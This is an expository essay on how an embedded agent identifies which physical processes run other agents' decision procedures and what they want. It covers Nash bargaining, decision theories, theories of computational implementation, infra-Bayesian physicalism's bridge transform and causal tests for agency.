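# How agents recognise other agents' decision procedures, and what that does to bargaining

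## What it means to recognise another decision procedure

Bargaining happens when two or more parties could all gain from an agreement but each prefer a different one. Game theorists have an exact account of bargaining, but it starts with the parties and their preferences already specified. An agent in the real world isn't given this information, so it has to work out which of the things around it make decisions, what those things want, and whether their decisions have any connection with its own.

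An agent here is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. Its decision procedure is the computation that turns its information into an action. Two separate machines can run the same decision procedure, and one machine can run several.

### A thermostat, a copy and a rival

Suppose an agent controls machinery in a building and draws on a shared supply of electricity. A thermostat, an exact copy of the agent on another machine, and a program with other aims that competes for the same supply are also in the building, and each affects how the agent's plans turn out.

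The thermostat switches the heater on when the room gets cold, and the heater takes power. The agent should learn that rule and plan around it, because making the thermostat an offer would not change its behaviour. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, treat thermostats as a borderline case. They do not count an existing thermostat as an agent, because it would go on switching exactly as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because its designers would probably have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring. The agent may therefore be able to bargain with the manufacturer.

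The copy may want the electricity for itself, just as the agent does, so their interests can conflict. But if both face the same situation with the same information, the copy will do whatever the agent does. Haggling is therefore pointless, and the agent should choose the action that would be best if both took it.

The agent needs to bargain, in the ordinary sense, only with the program that has other aims. That program can reject a bad proposal and accept a good one, and its choice does not simply mirror the agent's. To bargain sensibly, the agent needs to know the program's aims and what the program will do if they fail to agree.

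Confusing these cases leads to bad decisions. An agent that treats the rival program as machinery will forecast a fixed demand for power, miss a deal that would have helped both, and then find that the demand shifts in response to its own behaviour. If it treats the thermostat as a bargainer, it gives something away and gets nothing back. *Agent Design Space*, part of an AI textbook, says that an agent can reasonably treat others as part of nature if they will not change what they do because of its actions. This rule of thumb works for thermostats but is less helpful for the copy, which does not react to the agent's action yet always matches it.

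### Three questions inside one task

The example suggests splitting recognition into three questions, because an agent can get any one of them wrong while getting the others right.

The copy and the original are made of different matter but share a computation. A description of the matter doesn't label that computation, so an agent has to infer which computations the world is running. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a mathematical theory of agents that are part of the physical world, does this with an operation called the bridge transform. It turns beliefs about computations and physics into beliefs about which computations are instantiated, meaning carried out by some part of the physical world.

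Recognising another decision procedure involves working out which computations are agents and what they want. Most are just processes, neither simple controllers like thermostats nor rivals, and looking useful is not evidence of agency. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. It reduces the flow optimally, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. Proposed tests of agency mostly try to distinguish that sort of accident from behaviour that would adapt if its effects were different. Kenton and colleagues also point out that real cases can be blurry, since people are close to perfectly agentic in some contexts but can be manipulated like tools in others.

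Another agent's choice can depend on one's own causally, as when a rival hears an offer and replies. It can also depend on it logically, meaning that both choices come from the same or related computations and neither causes the other. Exact copies are the extreme case of logical dependence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways agents come to resemble each other. They can share an origin, like organisms that share genes or AI systems built from one base model, or they can arrive separately at similar strategies because they faced a similar task.

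An agent can know a program's goals exactly without knowing whether the program's choice varies with the agent's own. Two agents may use nearly the same reasoning to pursue opposite goals, or unrelated reasoning to pursue the same goals.

### Why game theory starts with the players

None of this comes up in an introductory course. Osborne (2005), in *Strategic and extensive games*, defines a strategic game as a set of players together with, for each player, a set of possible actions and a preference relation over the combinations of everyone's actions. His first example is the prisoner's dilemma. With the usual labels for the two actions, and the row player's payoff first, it looks like this:

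| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of actions where neither player can gain by changing theirs alone.

The definition of the prisoner's dilemma already supplies nearly everything that recognition would have to discover. It specifies two players and their payoffs, and *A course in game theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1994) assumes more generally that decision-makers pursue "well-defined exogenous objectives". The usual ways of solving such a game also settle whether the players' choices depend on each other. Osborne notes that they implicitly assume each player commits to an action independently, before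 knowing what the others have chosen. Correlated equilibrium, a looser solution concept that he also covers, allows players to act on related random signals. But a player who considers disobeying a signal still takes the others' strategies as fixed, so the outcome of the prisoner's dilemma is the same.

This becomes a problem when the reasoner is one of the things under study, unlike an economist studying two firms, who knows which firms they are. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he observes only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives in the real world. She is smaller than her world and made of the same material, and no controller marks where she stops and the rest begins. Her world may also contain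 copies of her. If two robots run the same source code and have had the same experiences, whether one robot controls both actions or only its own depends on where we draw the boundary around "yourself".

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) object in *Reflective Oracles* that game theory needs an explicit list of players, although real players are ordinary physical objects, no more special than rocks or clouds. Doing without the list is hard even for agents with unlimited computing power. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that have each other's source code and can predict each other correctly. If the first plays heads, the second foresees it and plays tails, but then the first foresees that and plays tails as well, which is a contradiction. Nor can the players predict each other by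 running each other's code, since each run would start another and neither program would finish.

Fallenstein and colleagues resolve this with an idealised device called a reflective oracle. A program can ask the oracle whether any given program of the same type outputs 1 with probability greater than p. When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. This removes the contradiction, since in matching pennies each player can choose heads with probability exactly one half. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who use such an oracle to choose their actions, treating their opponents as an ordinary part of the environment, play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle.

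The result is elegant, but it explains less about recognition than it might seem to. Each agent is given a model of what would follow from each of its actions. In that model, the other agents' programs run unchanged whatever the agent does, so independence is still an assumption. The agent also never learns that it is predicting another agent. It doesn't need to know this to choose a best reply, which requires only a forecast of the opponent's move, but a bargainer also needs to know the opponent's preferences.

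### What would happen otherwise

The discussion so far has relied on counterfactuals, which describe what would happen if an agent chose or computed something other than it does. An agent that compares its options needs a counterfactual for each option it will not take. Alexei gets his by imagining a different button press, but it is much less clear what Emmy's are. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) observe in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that a deterministic procedure in a deterministic world will select exactly one action, so every alternative describes a world in which a deterministic process does something that it doesn't do.

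Demski and Garrabrant show that this can fail even in a simple choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. An agent that knows it will take the five gives taking the ten probability zero, so calculating its expected payoff conditional on taking the ten involves dividing by zero. An agent that reasons by searching for proofs can do worse. Under some ways of setting up the search, it finds a valid proof that taking the ten yields nothing, so it takes the five. The proof is valid because the agent does take the five, which makes the premise that it takes the ten false, and a false premise implies anything.

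Adding a little uncertainty does not reliably solve the problem. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost sure to pick the worse option and would pick the better one only if cosmic rays had damaged its circuits. This agent would treat picking the better option as evidence that it is damaged, so that option looks bad to it.

The main decision theories differ in which counterfactuals they use:

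- Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best causal consequences. It holds fixed everything that the action does not cause.
- Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news, the one with the highest expected utility given that the agent takes it.
- Functional decision theory treats the choice as the output of a computation, and recommends the output that would be best if every instance of that computation produced it.
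- Updateless decision theory selects a whole policy, a rule that gives an action for every possible history of observations, by how well the policy does as judged before any observation comes in. In Wei Dai's version it also treats the choice as the output of an algorithm, wherever that algorithm runs.

Against an exact copy in the prisoner's dilemma, causal decision theory recommends defection, and the other three, on their standard readings, recommend cooperation. An agent can therefore know that it faces a copy and still get a payoff of 1 instead of 2, because its decision theory does not use that knowledge.

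Choosing policies instead of single actions matters most when somebody else can predict the agent's reaction. Soares and Fallenstein's example is a blackmailer who makes a demand only after predicting that the target will pay.

### Dividing ten units

The agent has an ordinary bargaining problem with the rival program, and the standard account of such problems is Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Nash describes each party's preferences with a utility function, which gives every prospect a number. Preferred prospects get higher numbers, and a gamble gets the probability-weighted average of its possible results' numbers. Each function's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so comparing two parties' functions doesn't show which party cares more.

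A bargaining problem consists of the set of payoff combinations that the parties could reach by agreement and the disagreement point, which is the payoffs they receive if they don't agree. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, stresses that an agreement requires everyone's consent, whereas any single party can cause disagreement by refusing. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no alternative makes one party better off without making another worse off. The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point.

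Let the agent and the program divide 10 units of electricity, each valuing every unit equally. Without an agreement the agent can still get 2 units from a generator of its own and the program gets 0. If the agent receives x and the program the rest, the product of their gains is

(x − 2)(10 − x).

An equal split gives a product of 3 × 5 = 15, as does a split of 7 and 3, where the gains are 5 and 3. The maximum is 16, at x = 6, where the agent gets 6 units, the program gets 4, and each gains 4. Agreement creates a surplus of 8 over what they would have had anyway, and they share it equally. Nash derives that both sides make the same profit whenever money can serve as the measure of utility for both.

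Nash derived the product rule from conditions that he thought a reasonable solution should meet. Kıbrıs's version has four: the outcome is Pareto optimal, parties in symmetric positions get equal payoffs, rescaling a party's utility function doesn't change the underlying outcome, and removing options that weren't chosen doesn't change the choice. The proof starts by rescaling the utilities so that disagreement is worth 0 to each party and the product-maximising point is worth 1 to each. No feasible point can then have payoffs that sum to more than 2, because some mixture of that point and (1, 1) would have a larger product. So the feasible set fits inside a larger symmetric set in which (1, 1) is the only point that is both symmetric and Pareto optimal. The first two conditions make (1, 1) the solution there, and the fourth keeps it the solution when the extra options are removed. The fourth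 condition is the controversial one, and Kıbrıs traces a rival solution to the dispute over it.

For recognition, though, the assumptions that come before the conditions matter more. Nash supposes that each party "has full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other". In Kıbrıs's account, "the researcher" identifies the possible agreements, determines what disagreement would lead to, and constructs the payoff functions before the theory begins. An agent in the building has no researcher to do this, so it must set the 0 in the example by judging what the program could do alone, and it also needs some way to get the program's utility function.

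Even a partial error about aims changes the result. Kıbrıs describes a negotiation in which the European Union and a candidate country must agree on a tariff between 0 and 1, and disagreement is worth nothing to either. The candidate wants a high tariff and the Union wants a low one. If both value the tariff linearly, the Nash solution is 1/2. If the candidate's utility is instead the square root of the tariff, which makes it averse to risk, the solution falls to 1/3. The candidate prefers a higher tariff in both cases, so an observer who knew only how it ranks the tariffs could not tell the cases apart.

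## Which computations the physical world runs

An agent in a building cannot bargain with a rival program there until it knows that some machine in the building is running that program. The machine's voltages do not by themselves determine which algorithm it is running. That also depends on a mapping from physical states to computational states. If any mapping is allowed, the rival program runs in the wall behind the server as well as on the server, and asking where it is has no useful answer.

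### Rocks and automata

Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that mappings really are that easy to construct. He considered finite-state automata, abstract machines with a finite list of states and a rule for moving between them. Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, A and B, and we watch a rock for seven minutes. Light, heat and gravity keep acting on the rock, so it is never in exactly the same physical condition twice. We can call the conditions it passes through in the first minute s1, those in the second s2, and so on up to s7. If we define A as "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and B as "s2, s4 or s6", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, and the laws of physics carry it from each condition to the next. With other definitions, the same rock runs any other automaton of this kind, and so does every ordinary object.

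David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's mapping fits only what the rock happened to do. An automaton's rule also covers states it never entered and inputs it never received. The rock implements the automaton only if it would have moved from A to B however it had reached A. A slightly warmer rock falls under none of Putnam's seven labels, so his mapping implies nothing about which state it would enter next.

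Chalmers himself showed that getting the counterfactual transitions right is still not quite enough. Any object with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where it is set has enough distinct states to pass the stricter test for every automaton without inputs. He therefore also required the physical system to match the program's structure. A program's state has parts, such as the bits in its memory. Each part must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and each physical part must respond to the others as the program specifies. A program with 100 bits of memory has about 10^30 possible states, and the physical parts would have to respond correctly in all of them, which no rock does by accident.

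So the agent can remove the wall and the air from its list and keep the server. The list is still not unique, because very simple computations run almost everywhere and a system that runs a complicated program also runs simpler ones. The agent also has to work out how a machine would behave in circumstances that never arise, which it can't observe.

### Two calculators

Functional decision theory depends more heavily than causal or evidential decision theory on facts about which computations the physical world runs. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) treats an agent as an instance of a decision algorithm. When the agent considers a different choice, it supposes that all instances of the algorithm change together. It therefore has to know where those instances are before it can know what its choice would change.

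MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that there is no fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that are identical, except that the foreign one shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means "negative" abroad as well, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then negates it, which is a different algorithm. If the sign marks positive numbers abroad, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks that the only facts here are about the two physical processes, and that which algorithm they run is a matter of interpretation. The same goes for a predictor who forecasts a person's choice by simulating that person. Whether she ran the person's algorithm or a different one depends on how her machine's symbols are read, so the advice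 of functional decision theory changes with the reading.

He also thinks a better theory of implementation might not help, since nearly all such theories let one process run many algorithms at once. Suppose some process underlying the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm. Functional decision theory would then have the agent imagine the economy changing along with its choice, even though that change is clearly irrelevant to what it should do.

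The sign convention seems to be the weaker half of this objection. The agent needs to know whether the other process would behave differently if the agent's own output were different, and a reversed label doesn't hide that. Suppose the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section against an inverted copy, a program that always does the opposite of what the agent does. The agent gets 0 if it cooperates and 3 if it defects, so it should defect. Against a true copy it should cooperate. The agent therefore has to know whether the other program copies or reverses its choice, but that is a fact about what the two programs do and doesn't depend on how anyone reads the symbols inside the machines.

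*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) turns this sort of reply into a procedure. Take two functions f and g, a relabelling a that turns inputs of f into inputs of g, and a relabelling b that does the same for outputs. The functions match if

g(a(x)) = b(f(x))

for every input x that the relabelling covers. The two calculators match, with b adding or removing the minus sign. The relabelling may lump inputs together, so that every way of typing "2+2=" counts as one input, and it may leave some inputs out. The agent looks only for matches that it can exploit, meaning that it can see how changing its own behaviour would change the world through the match and gain from doing so. If it finds none, it falls back on causal decision theory. Nobody has proposed an exploitable match between a person's brain and the US economy, so the economy drops out.

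This gives a usable answer by changing the question from what a process really runs to what the agent can do with the resemblance. The essay accepts that two agents with different skill at finding matches will end up with different lists. It also relies on human judgement to decide when a match is genuine, and predicts objections on that point.

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, defended the older idea in his comments on MacAskill's critique. He argued that anyone who thinks suffering depends on which computations a brain performs already needs facts about implementation, whatever their decision theory. He also suggested that these dependences might be subjective, as probabilities are for a Bayesian. But he granted that extra indeterminacy is a drawback, and that a successful account must not make the economy depend on the agent's choice. The other half of MacAskill's objection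 therefore remains a requirement that some theory has to meet.

### Starting from physics and computation together

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism in 2021. The theory starts with beliefs about how the physical world would differ if a program's output were different, rather than with a machine and the question of which algorithm it implements. In episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022), Kosoy gave Filan an informal version of the test, which is that the universe runs a computation when the physical world looks different in the counterfactuals for the computation's different outputs.

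Chalmers also appeals to counterfactuals, but his are about what the machine would do if it were in another state or received another input. Kosoy and Appel hold the input fixed and ask what the world would look like if the program gave a different output, even though only one output is mathematically possible. Their test also counts against Putnam's rock, because an agent that thinks the rock would warm and cool in the same way whatever the automaton's rule produced has no grounds for saying that the rock runs the automaton.

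Their original aim was to let an agent describe a world that contains it. Standard models of an ideal agent describe the world through the agent's own observations and actions, so the laws of physics alone are not a complete hypothesis. The agent also needs bridge rules, which translate between the fundamental quantities of physics and its observations, such as the pixels of its camera. Kosoy gives the example of a towel thrown over the camera. An agent that prefers short hypotheses takes seriously the idea that physics changes when every pixel turns black, because that hypothesis is short in the language of pixels. It is very long in the language of physics, where a covered camera is not a special event.

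Such an agent gives itself a privileged place in its world-model and represents other decision-makers only as regularities in what it sees. Kosoy and Appel's agent has no privileged place, so it has to search the world for its own computation, and the same search can find other agents' computations.

The theory needs three ingredients.

A **computational universe** assigns every program on a fixed, finite list one output from a fixed, finite set. Γ is the set of all such assignments. Most of them are wrong; one might assign 42 to the program that computes 7 × 9. Ten programs with one-bit outputs give 2^10 = 1,024 computational universes. Programs that never halt also get a made-up output, which does no harm because no observation could ever bear on it.

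Φ is the set of physical states, the ways the physical world could be. Each state is usually a complete history. Each hypothesis can have its own Φ, so one hypothesis may describe tennis balls and another quantum fields.

A hypothesis is a joint belief about pairs of a computational universe and a physical state. Its most important part is the connection between the two. For example, when a computer is about to display the result of a program, the agent may not know the result or what number will appear, but still be sure that they will be equal.

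The belief is a set of weightings over these pairs. The agent assigns no further weights to the members of the set, so its uncertainty about them is Knightian. Each weighting is like a probability distribution, except that its total may be less than 1. The set is closed and convex, meaning it contains its own limits and mixtures. It also contains every weighting that is lower everywhere than one of its members. The agent evaluates a plan by its highest expected loss under any weighting in the set.

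### The bridge transform

The bridge transform adds a third item to each pair, a set α of the computational universes that the physical state leaves open. If every universe in α gives 63 for 7 × 9, the physical state registers that result, and the computation runs. If the universes in α disagree about 7 × 9, nothing in the physical world depends on the answer, so nobody has worked it out in their head or arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid. In intermediate cases, α may narrow a result to three possibilities out of ten, or fix only that two programs agree.

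A weighting over these triples belongs to the bridge transform if it meets two conditions.

1. In every triple with positive weight, the computational universe is a member of α, so the physical state never registers anything false.
2. Take any rule that replaces each computational universe with some computational universe, possibly the same one. Apply it to every triple, leaving α and the physical state as they are. Discard the weight of any triple whose new universe is outside its α. Then forget α. The weighting over pairs that remains must be one that the original hypothesis allowed.

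The second condition lets the results of computations vary freely as long as the facts registered physically stay fixed. If a physical state carries no information about a program's output, then changing the output while keeping the physical state must give a combination that the agent already considered possible. Kosoy and Appel admit that they did not arrive at the definition from this interpretation, and that they justify it mostly by its mathematical properties.

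### One program and one light

The smallest interesting case has one program with output 0 or 1 and a physical world that consists of one indicator light. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output, but it knows how the light would behave in each case:

| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| **If the output is 0** | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| **If the output is 1** | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **Smaller of the two** | 0.2 | 0.3 |

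With one program, α can be {0}, {1} or {0, 1}. The first two mean that the program runs and the light registers its output. The third means that the program does not run.

Suppose someone claims that the output is 0 and the program certainly does not run. Then all the weight is on α = {0, 1}, with 0.7 on "light on" and 0.3 on "light off". The second condition lets us change the output to 1 and keep everything else, which gives output 1 and the light on with probability 0.7. The hypothesis allows at most 0.2, so the claim fails.

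The most weight that can survive the change is the smaller number in each column, 0.2 for "light on" and 0.3 for "light off", which add up to 0.5. If the output is 0, the remaining 0.5 has to go on "light on" with α = {0}, where the program runs. If the output is 1, it has to go on "light off" with α = {1}.

The general formula uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

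½(|0.7 − 0.2| + |0.3 − 0.8|) = 0.5.

Kosoy and Appel prove that the upper probability that the program is not run equals 1 minus this distance. The upper probability is the highest value that any weighting in the set gives, and here it is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the light behaved identically under both outputs, the distance would be 0 and the program might well not be running. If the two distributions had no overlap, the distance would be 1 and the program would certainly be running.

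An agent can use this test to look for its rival. The program is the rival's code given an offer of 4 units, its outputs are "accept" and "reject", and a power meter replaces the light. The agent asks whether the meter would read differently if the code gave the other output. This tests for the rival on only one input, so a rival that never receives the offer may be running without running that computation.

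The case also shows how the theory handles MacAskill's foreign calculator. Suppose one hypothesis says the light is on exactly when the output is 1, and another says it is on exactly when the output is 0. The program runs under both hypotheses, because the light depends on the output. The light stops revealing the output only if the agent mixes the two hypotheses half and half before applying the bridge transform, because the mixture doesn't record which convention holds. Kosoy and Appel avoid this by transforming each hypothesis separately and mixing afterwards.

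The US economy is a harder case. The bridge transform allows a hypothesis on which the economy varies with the agent's output, and the economy would then register that output. The prior should exclude this hypothesis. In Filan's interview, Kosoy wants a simplicity prior, which initially allows every pattern of dependence but favours those with short descriptions, and evidence then narrows them down. A contrived link between the agent's code and the economy would need a long description. This is a sensible answer to MacAskill, but it makes implementation depend on the choice of prior, which Kosoy and Appel did not define explicitly.

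### Why one probability distribution won't do

An ordinary Bayesian would replace the set of weightings with a single probability distribution. Suppose it makes output 0 certain. Any weight on "not run" would still have to be allowed after changing the output to 1, but the distribution gives output 1 probability zero. So no weight can go on "not run", and the program counts as running even if the light doesn't depend on its output.

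Giving outputs 0 and 1 probability one half each doesn't help. If there were any weight on "not run", setting the output to 0 in all of those cases would raise the probability of output 0 above one half, which contradicts the single distribution. So no complete distribution can put any weight on "not run", and the same argument works for every program on the list. Under Bayesian hypotheses, more or less, everything runs all the time, which would be as useless for finding a rival as Putnam's mappings.

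Knightian uncertainty fixes this because the original set already contains a distribution for each possible output. It also supplies the counterfactuals that caused trouble in the choice between five and ten dollars. To consider what would happen if a program returned 0, the agent keeps only the weightings that give zero to every other output. As long as the agent has Knightian uncertainty about its own choice, some complete distributions remain for each option, so it never divides by zero.

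Averaging the set into one distribution doesn't always give the same benefit. In Kosoy's counterexample, an agent sees one bit a day and has good hypotheses about the even days but none about the odd ones. If it fills the gap by treating the odd bits as fair coin flips, when a third of them are really ones, it may never settle on the right hypothesis about the even days. An agent that keeps the whole set has a guarantee as long as the truth lies somewhere in it. Worlds with several agents always contain gaps like this, because two agents that try to predict each other can't both hold a complete model of the other.

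The Bayesian failure also makes it unclear whether there is an objective answer to which programs run. If a hypothesis treats a fact about computations as certain, the physical world counts as registering that fact, so whether a program runs seems to depend on what the agent believes. Kosoy and Appel point out that the agent is itself physical. Once it has learned a fact, its memory records that fact, and a second agent that knows this must agree that the world now registers it. Kosoy and Appel leave open whether this argument can be extended to a general proof that such agents agree. This matters for bargaining because two parties with different knowledge could list different agents as present.

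It also means that an agent which works out exactly how the rival would answer an offer has run the rival on that offer. The theory treats a rough argument that the rival would probably refuse a bad deal as partial knowledge, which narrows the possible results without running the full computation. A complete simulation in the agent's own memory counts as much as a run on the rival's server. An entry on the list therefore doesn't show that the rival has its own machine or any control over the electricity.

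### Finding oneself, and not counting copies

An agent locates itself by applying the test to its own source code. Kosoy describes an agent checking whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. Its code takes a history of observations and actions and returns an action. The agent compares a world in which its code responds to the red room by raising the left hand with one in which it raises the right. If the two worlds differ physically, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see the red room; otherwise, the agent has no reason to expect it.

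This test doesn't count copies that run on the same input. It gives the same result for a universe that runs the agent's code on that input once and a universe that runs it eighty times. Kosoy defends this by saying she sees no principled place to draw the line between one copy and two. Two servers in different rooms look like two copies, and perhaps they still do when they stand side by side, but it is less clear how to count one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, or one with thicker wires. Copies that receive different inputs do count separately, because they are different computations.

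Ten servers that run the rival's code on identical inputs therefore count as one entry on the agent's list of computations. A bargaining rule that gave every machine a vote would need a separate count of machines. The number of servers can still make a physical difference, since ten draw more power than one.

The agent also has to decide which runs of its code to treat as its own choices. Kosoy and Appel rule out treating every run this way, because somebody could simulate the agent waking up with memories of things that never happened, and an agent that counted such runs as its own could never trust its memory enough to learn. They instead count the agent as controlling its output on a history only if the universe also ran its code on each earlier stage of that history, and the actions it remembers are ones it would really have taken. All other runs are external facts to the agent, so finding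 its own code running somewhere isn't enough to show that it controls the output there. Kosoy and Appel call this definition tentative.

In this theory, an agent's loss function depends only on which computations run and what they output, so all agents of this kind have preferences over the same things. That would help a bargainer, who could compare its rival's aims with its own without translating between two sets of sensors. The drawback is that simulations count as the real thing. An agent that wants paperclips is satisfied if the world runs a simulation of a physics with many paperclips in it, whether or not any physical paperclips are made.

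Kosoy and Appel use the same machinery to define how intelligent a program is, and Kosoy later based PreDCA, a proposal for aligning AI, on it. Even so, she told Filan that she doesn't think physicalism is needed to study agents that read each other's source code, at least to begin with. She thinks it matters more when the parties have no causal contact, because each must then ask whether the other exists and how much weight to give it. The answers are also hard to compute. Ten one-bit programs give 2^1,024 possible sets α, and with a fully general simplicity prior the calculation is impossible even in principle. Simpler priors make it feasible in some cases.

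### Running can be proved, not running cannot

In the worked case, the probability that the program runs can be anything from 0.5 to 1. The probability of "not run" is at most 0.5, and it can be zero because the two conditions allow us to move all the weight to {0} when the output is 0 and to {1} when it is 1.

If a weighting belongs to the bridge transform, it still belongs after any α shrinks, as long as α still contains the true computational universe. A smaller α means more results are registered, so an agent can be certain that a program runs but never that it doesn't.

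The reason is that any description of the world might leave something out. An agent that describes the building in terms of furniture misses the computations in the servers, but it may find them if it switches to circuits. Kosoy notes that even a description in terms of quantum fields might leave out some finer structure that encodes further programs. Kosoy and Appel wanted the agent's uncertainty to shrink as its descriptions became more detailed, without bringing back possibilities it had excluded. An agent that declared a program absent and later found it would break that rule.

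An agent can therefore confirm that the rival is present, but it can never confirm that it has identified every party. Nash's theory and Osborne's games both start with a complete list of players, so there is a gap between the two subjects. In practice, we would want the agent to act as if the unseen parties were absent, but the way the theory handles preferences makes even that difficult.

The agent evaluates each plan by its worst case. Suppose it would prefer that a certain program not run. It can never rule out that the program runs, so the worst case of every plan includes the program running, and the preference doesn't affect its choices. Kosoy and Appel show that any loss function has the same effect as one that never increases when more computations run. Their monotonicity principle requires loss functions to have this form.

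Take a selfish agent with only two possible experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. Writing L for its loss, the principle requires

L(neither) ≥ L(red only) ≥ L(both),

and the same with green in place of red. The agent may prefer red to green, but it can't regard either as worse than nothing. For such an agent death is the worst possible outcome, and creating further copies of itself never does harm. In Kosoy and Appel's own construction, the best-off copy determines the loss. For an agent that cares about the whole world, no world can be worse than the destruction of everything.

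People don't think like this. Most of us can imagine a life or a world worse than none, and would make sacrifices to prevent it. Kosoy and Appel offer several responses without settling on one. They think it most plausible that humans are not perfect physicalists, and that a theory of human preferences needs something extra. The formalism might also be wrong. Or an agent might never be sure that death is final, and the chance of an afterlife would make death better than the worst case. The last response they list is to accept the consequences.

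They also argue that the practical damage might be small, because a choice between destruction and something worse would rarely arise unless things had already gone badly wrong. But one of their exceptions is a bargaining problem. An AI that seeks a compromise between two users might create a separate world for each. If Alice's world contained things that Bob would consider atrocities, a monotone loss function for Bob could not assign the plan a higher loss because of them. Anyone who uses the theory to infer another agent's aims faces the same limitation, because the theory can't represent a wish that some program should not run, even if that is the agent's strongest wish.

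### The conservative bridge transform

In April 2025 Marcus Ogren presented a version that avoids monotonicity, using mathematics he credits to Kosoy. He calls the original the liberal bridge transform and the new one the conservative bridge transform. The conservative transform starts with the liberal result and keeps only the weightings whose sets α can't be enlarged, meaning those with as little computation running as the conditions allow. It then adds back whatever is needed to make the result a proper set of weightings that respects free variation of unregistered outputs.

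In the light example, every complete distribution that remains gives "not run" a probability of exactly 0.5, whereas the liberal version allowed anything from 0 to 0.5. If the light behaved the same way under both outputs, an agent using the conservative version would conclude that the program is not running. Such an agent can also prefer that a program not run and act on that preference. Selfish agents with several copies no longer have to care only about the copy that is best off.

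The conservative transform breaks the rule about uncertainty that motivated the liberal version. Ogren's counterexample has one program with two possible outputs and only one possible physical state. If the agent knows nothing about the output, the program does not count as running under the conservative transform, because there is nothing for the output to affect. If the agent then becomes certain that the output is 1, its belief is strictly more precise, yet the program now counts as running, a possibility that the earlier result had excluded. The liberal transform never does this, since it already allowed for the program running when the agent knew nothing about the output.

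Kosoy and Appel considered a similar way around the problem in 2021 but rejected it because they expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. It is still unknown whether it would. Ogren calls the missing connection to learning theory the biggest hole in infra-Bayesian physicalism, and nobody has proved bounds on how much such an agent loses while it learns what kind of world it is in.

The conservative transform is probably the more useful of the two for an agent listing other parties, because it can return the answer "nobody is running that program here". The agent has to treat that answer as provisional. It may inspect a machine, find that nothing depends on a rival's code and remove the rival from the list, then have to put the rival back after working out for itself what the code would have returned.

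## Which computations are agents, and what they want

Suppose the agent in the building has found four programs running on a server: a clock, a thermostat controller, a nightly backup routine and the rival. The backup routine may use as much power as the rival, and a list of running computations doesn't show which of the two would respond to an offer.

An agent has two ways to find out whether a program is also an agent. It can change what the program's actions lead to and see whether the program starts acting differently. Or it can watch the program without intervening and work out how well a goal explains what it does.

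### Changing what the actions do

Kenton and colleagues take the experimental route. Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

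0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. Now make the ice worse, so that the mouse goes the way it chose only a quarter of the time. The two numbers swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change should choose left.

Kenton and colleagues split each variable into two parts. One is its value on a particular occasion, such as the square where the mouse ends up. The other is its mechanism, the rule that produces that value, such as how slippery the ice is. The mouse's mechanism is its decision rule. The experimenter wants to know whether that rule responds to the other mechanisms, and why.

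Their first algorithm takes as input the results of experiments on all the variables and mechanisms, and produces a graph in two steps.

1. Hold everything fixed except one pair. Vary one member of the pair, and draw an arrow to the other if it changes.
2. Take each arrow from one mechanism to another, say from W's to V's. Cut W off from everything that it affects and check that V's mechanism still responds to W's. Then cut V off from everything that it affects and check that the response stops. If both checks succeed, mark the arrow as terminal.

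When the experimenter moves the cheese, the mouse's rule changes. Getting the cheese affects nothing further in the model, so it has no effects to cut. If the mouse's choice no longer affects where it goes, the mouse has no reason to adapt, so its rule stops responding to the cheese. The arrow from the cheese to the rule is therefore terminal. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops caring about the ice, so the arrow from the ice to the rule isn't terminal and the mouse cared about the ice only for the sake of the cheese.

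The second algorithm uses the graph to identify the agents and what each one wants. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow points to its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

The thermostat controller passes this test only when considered together with the factory that designed it, because only the designers would respond if the heater were rewired. Kenton and colleagues take the same view of most programs trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program according to the rewards it earns. They count the training process as an agent, but usually not the finished program, because it won't change if its actions start to have different effects.

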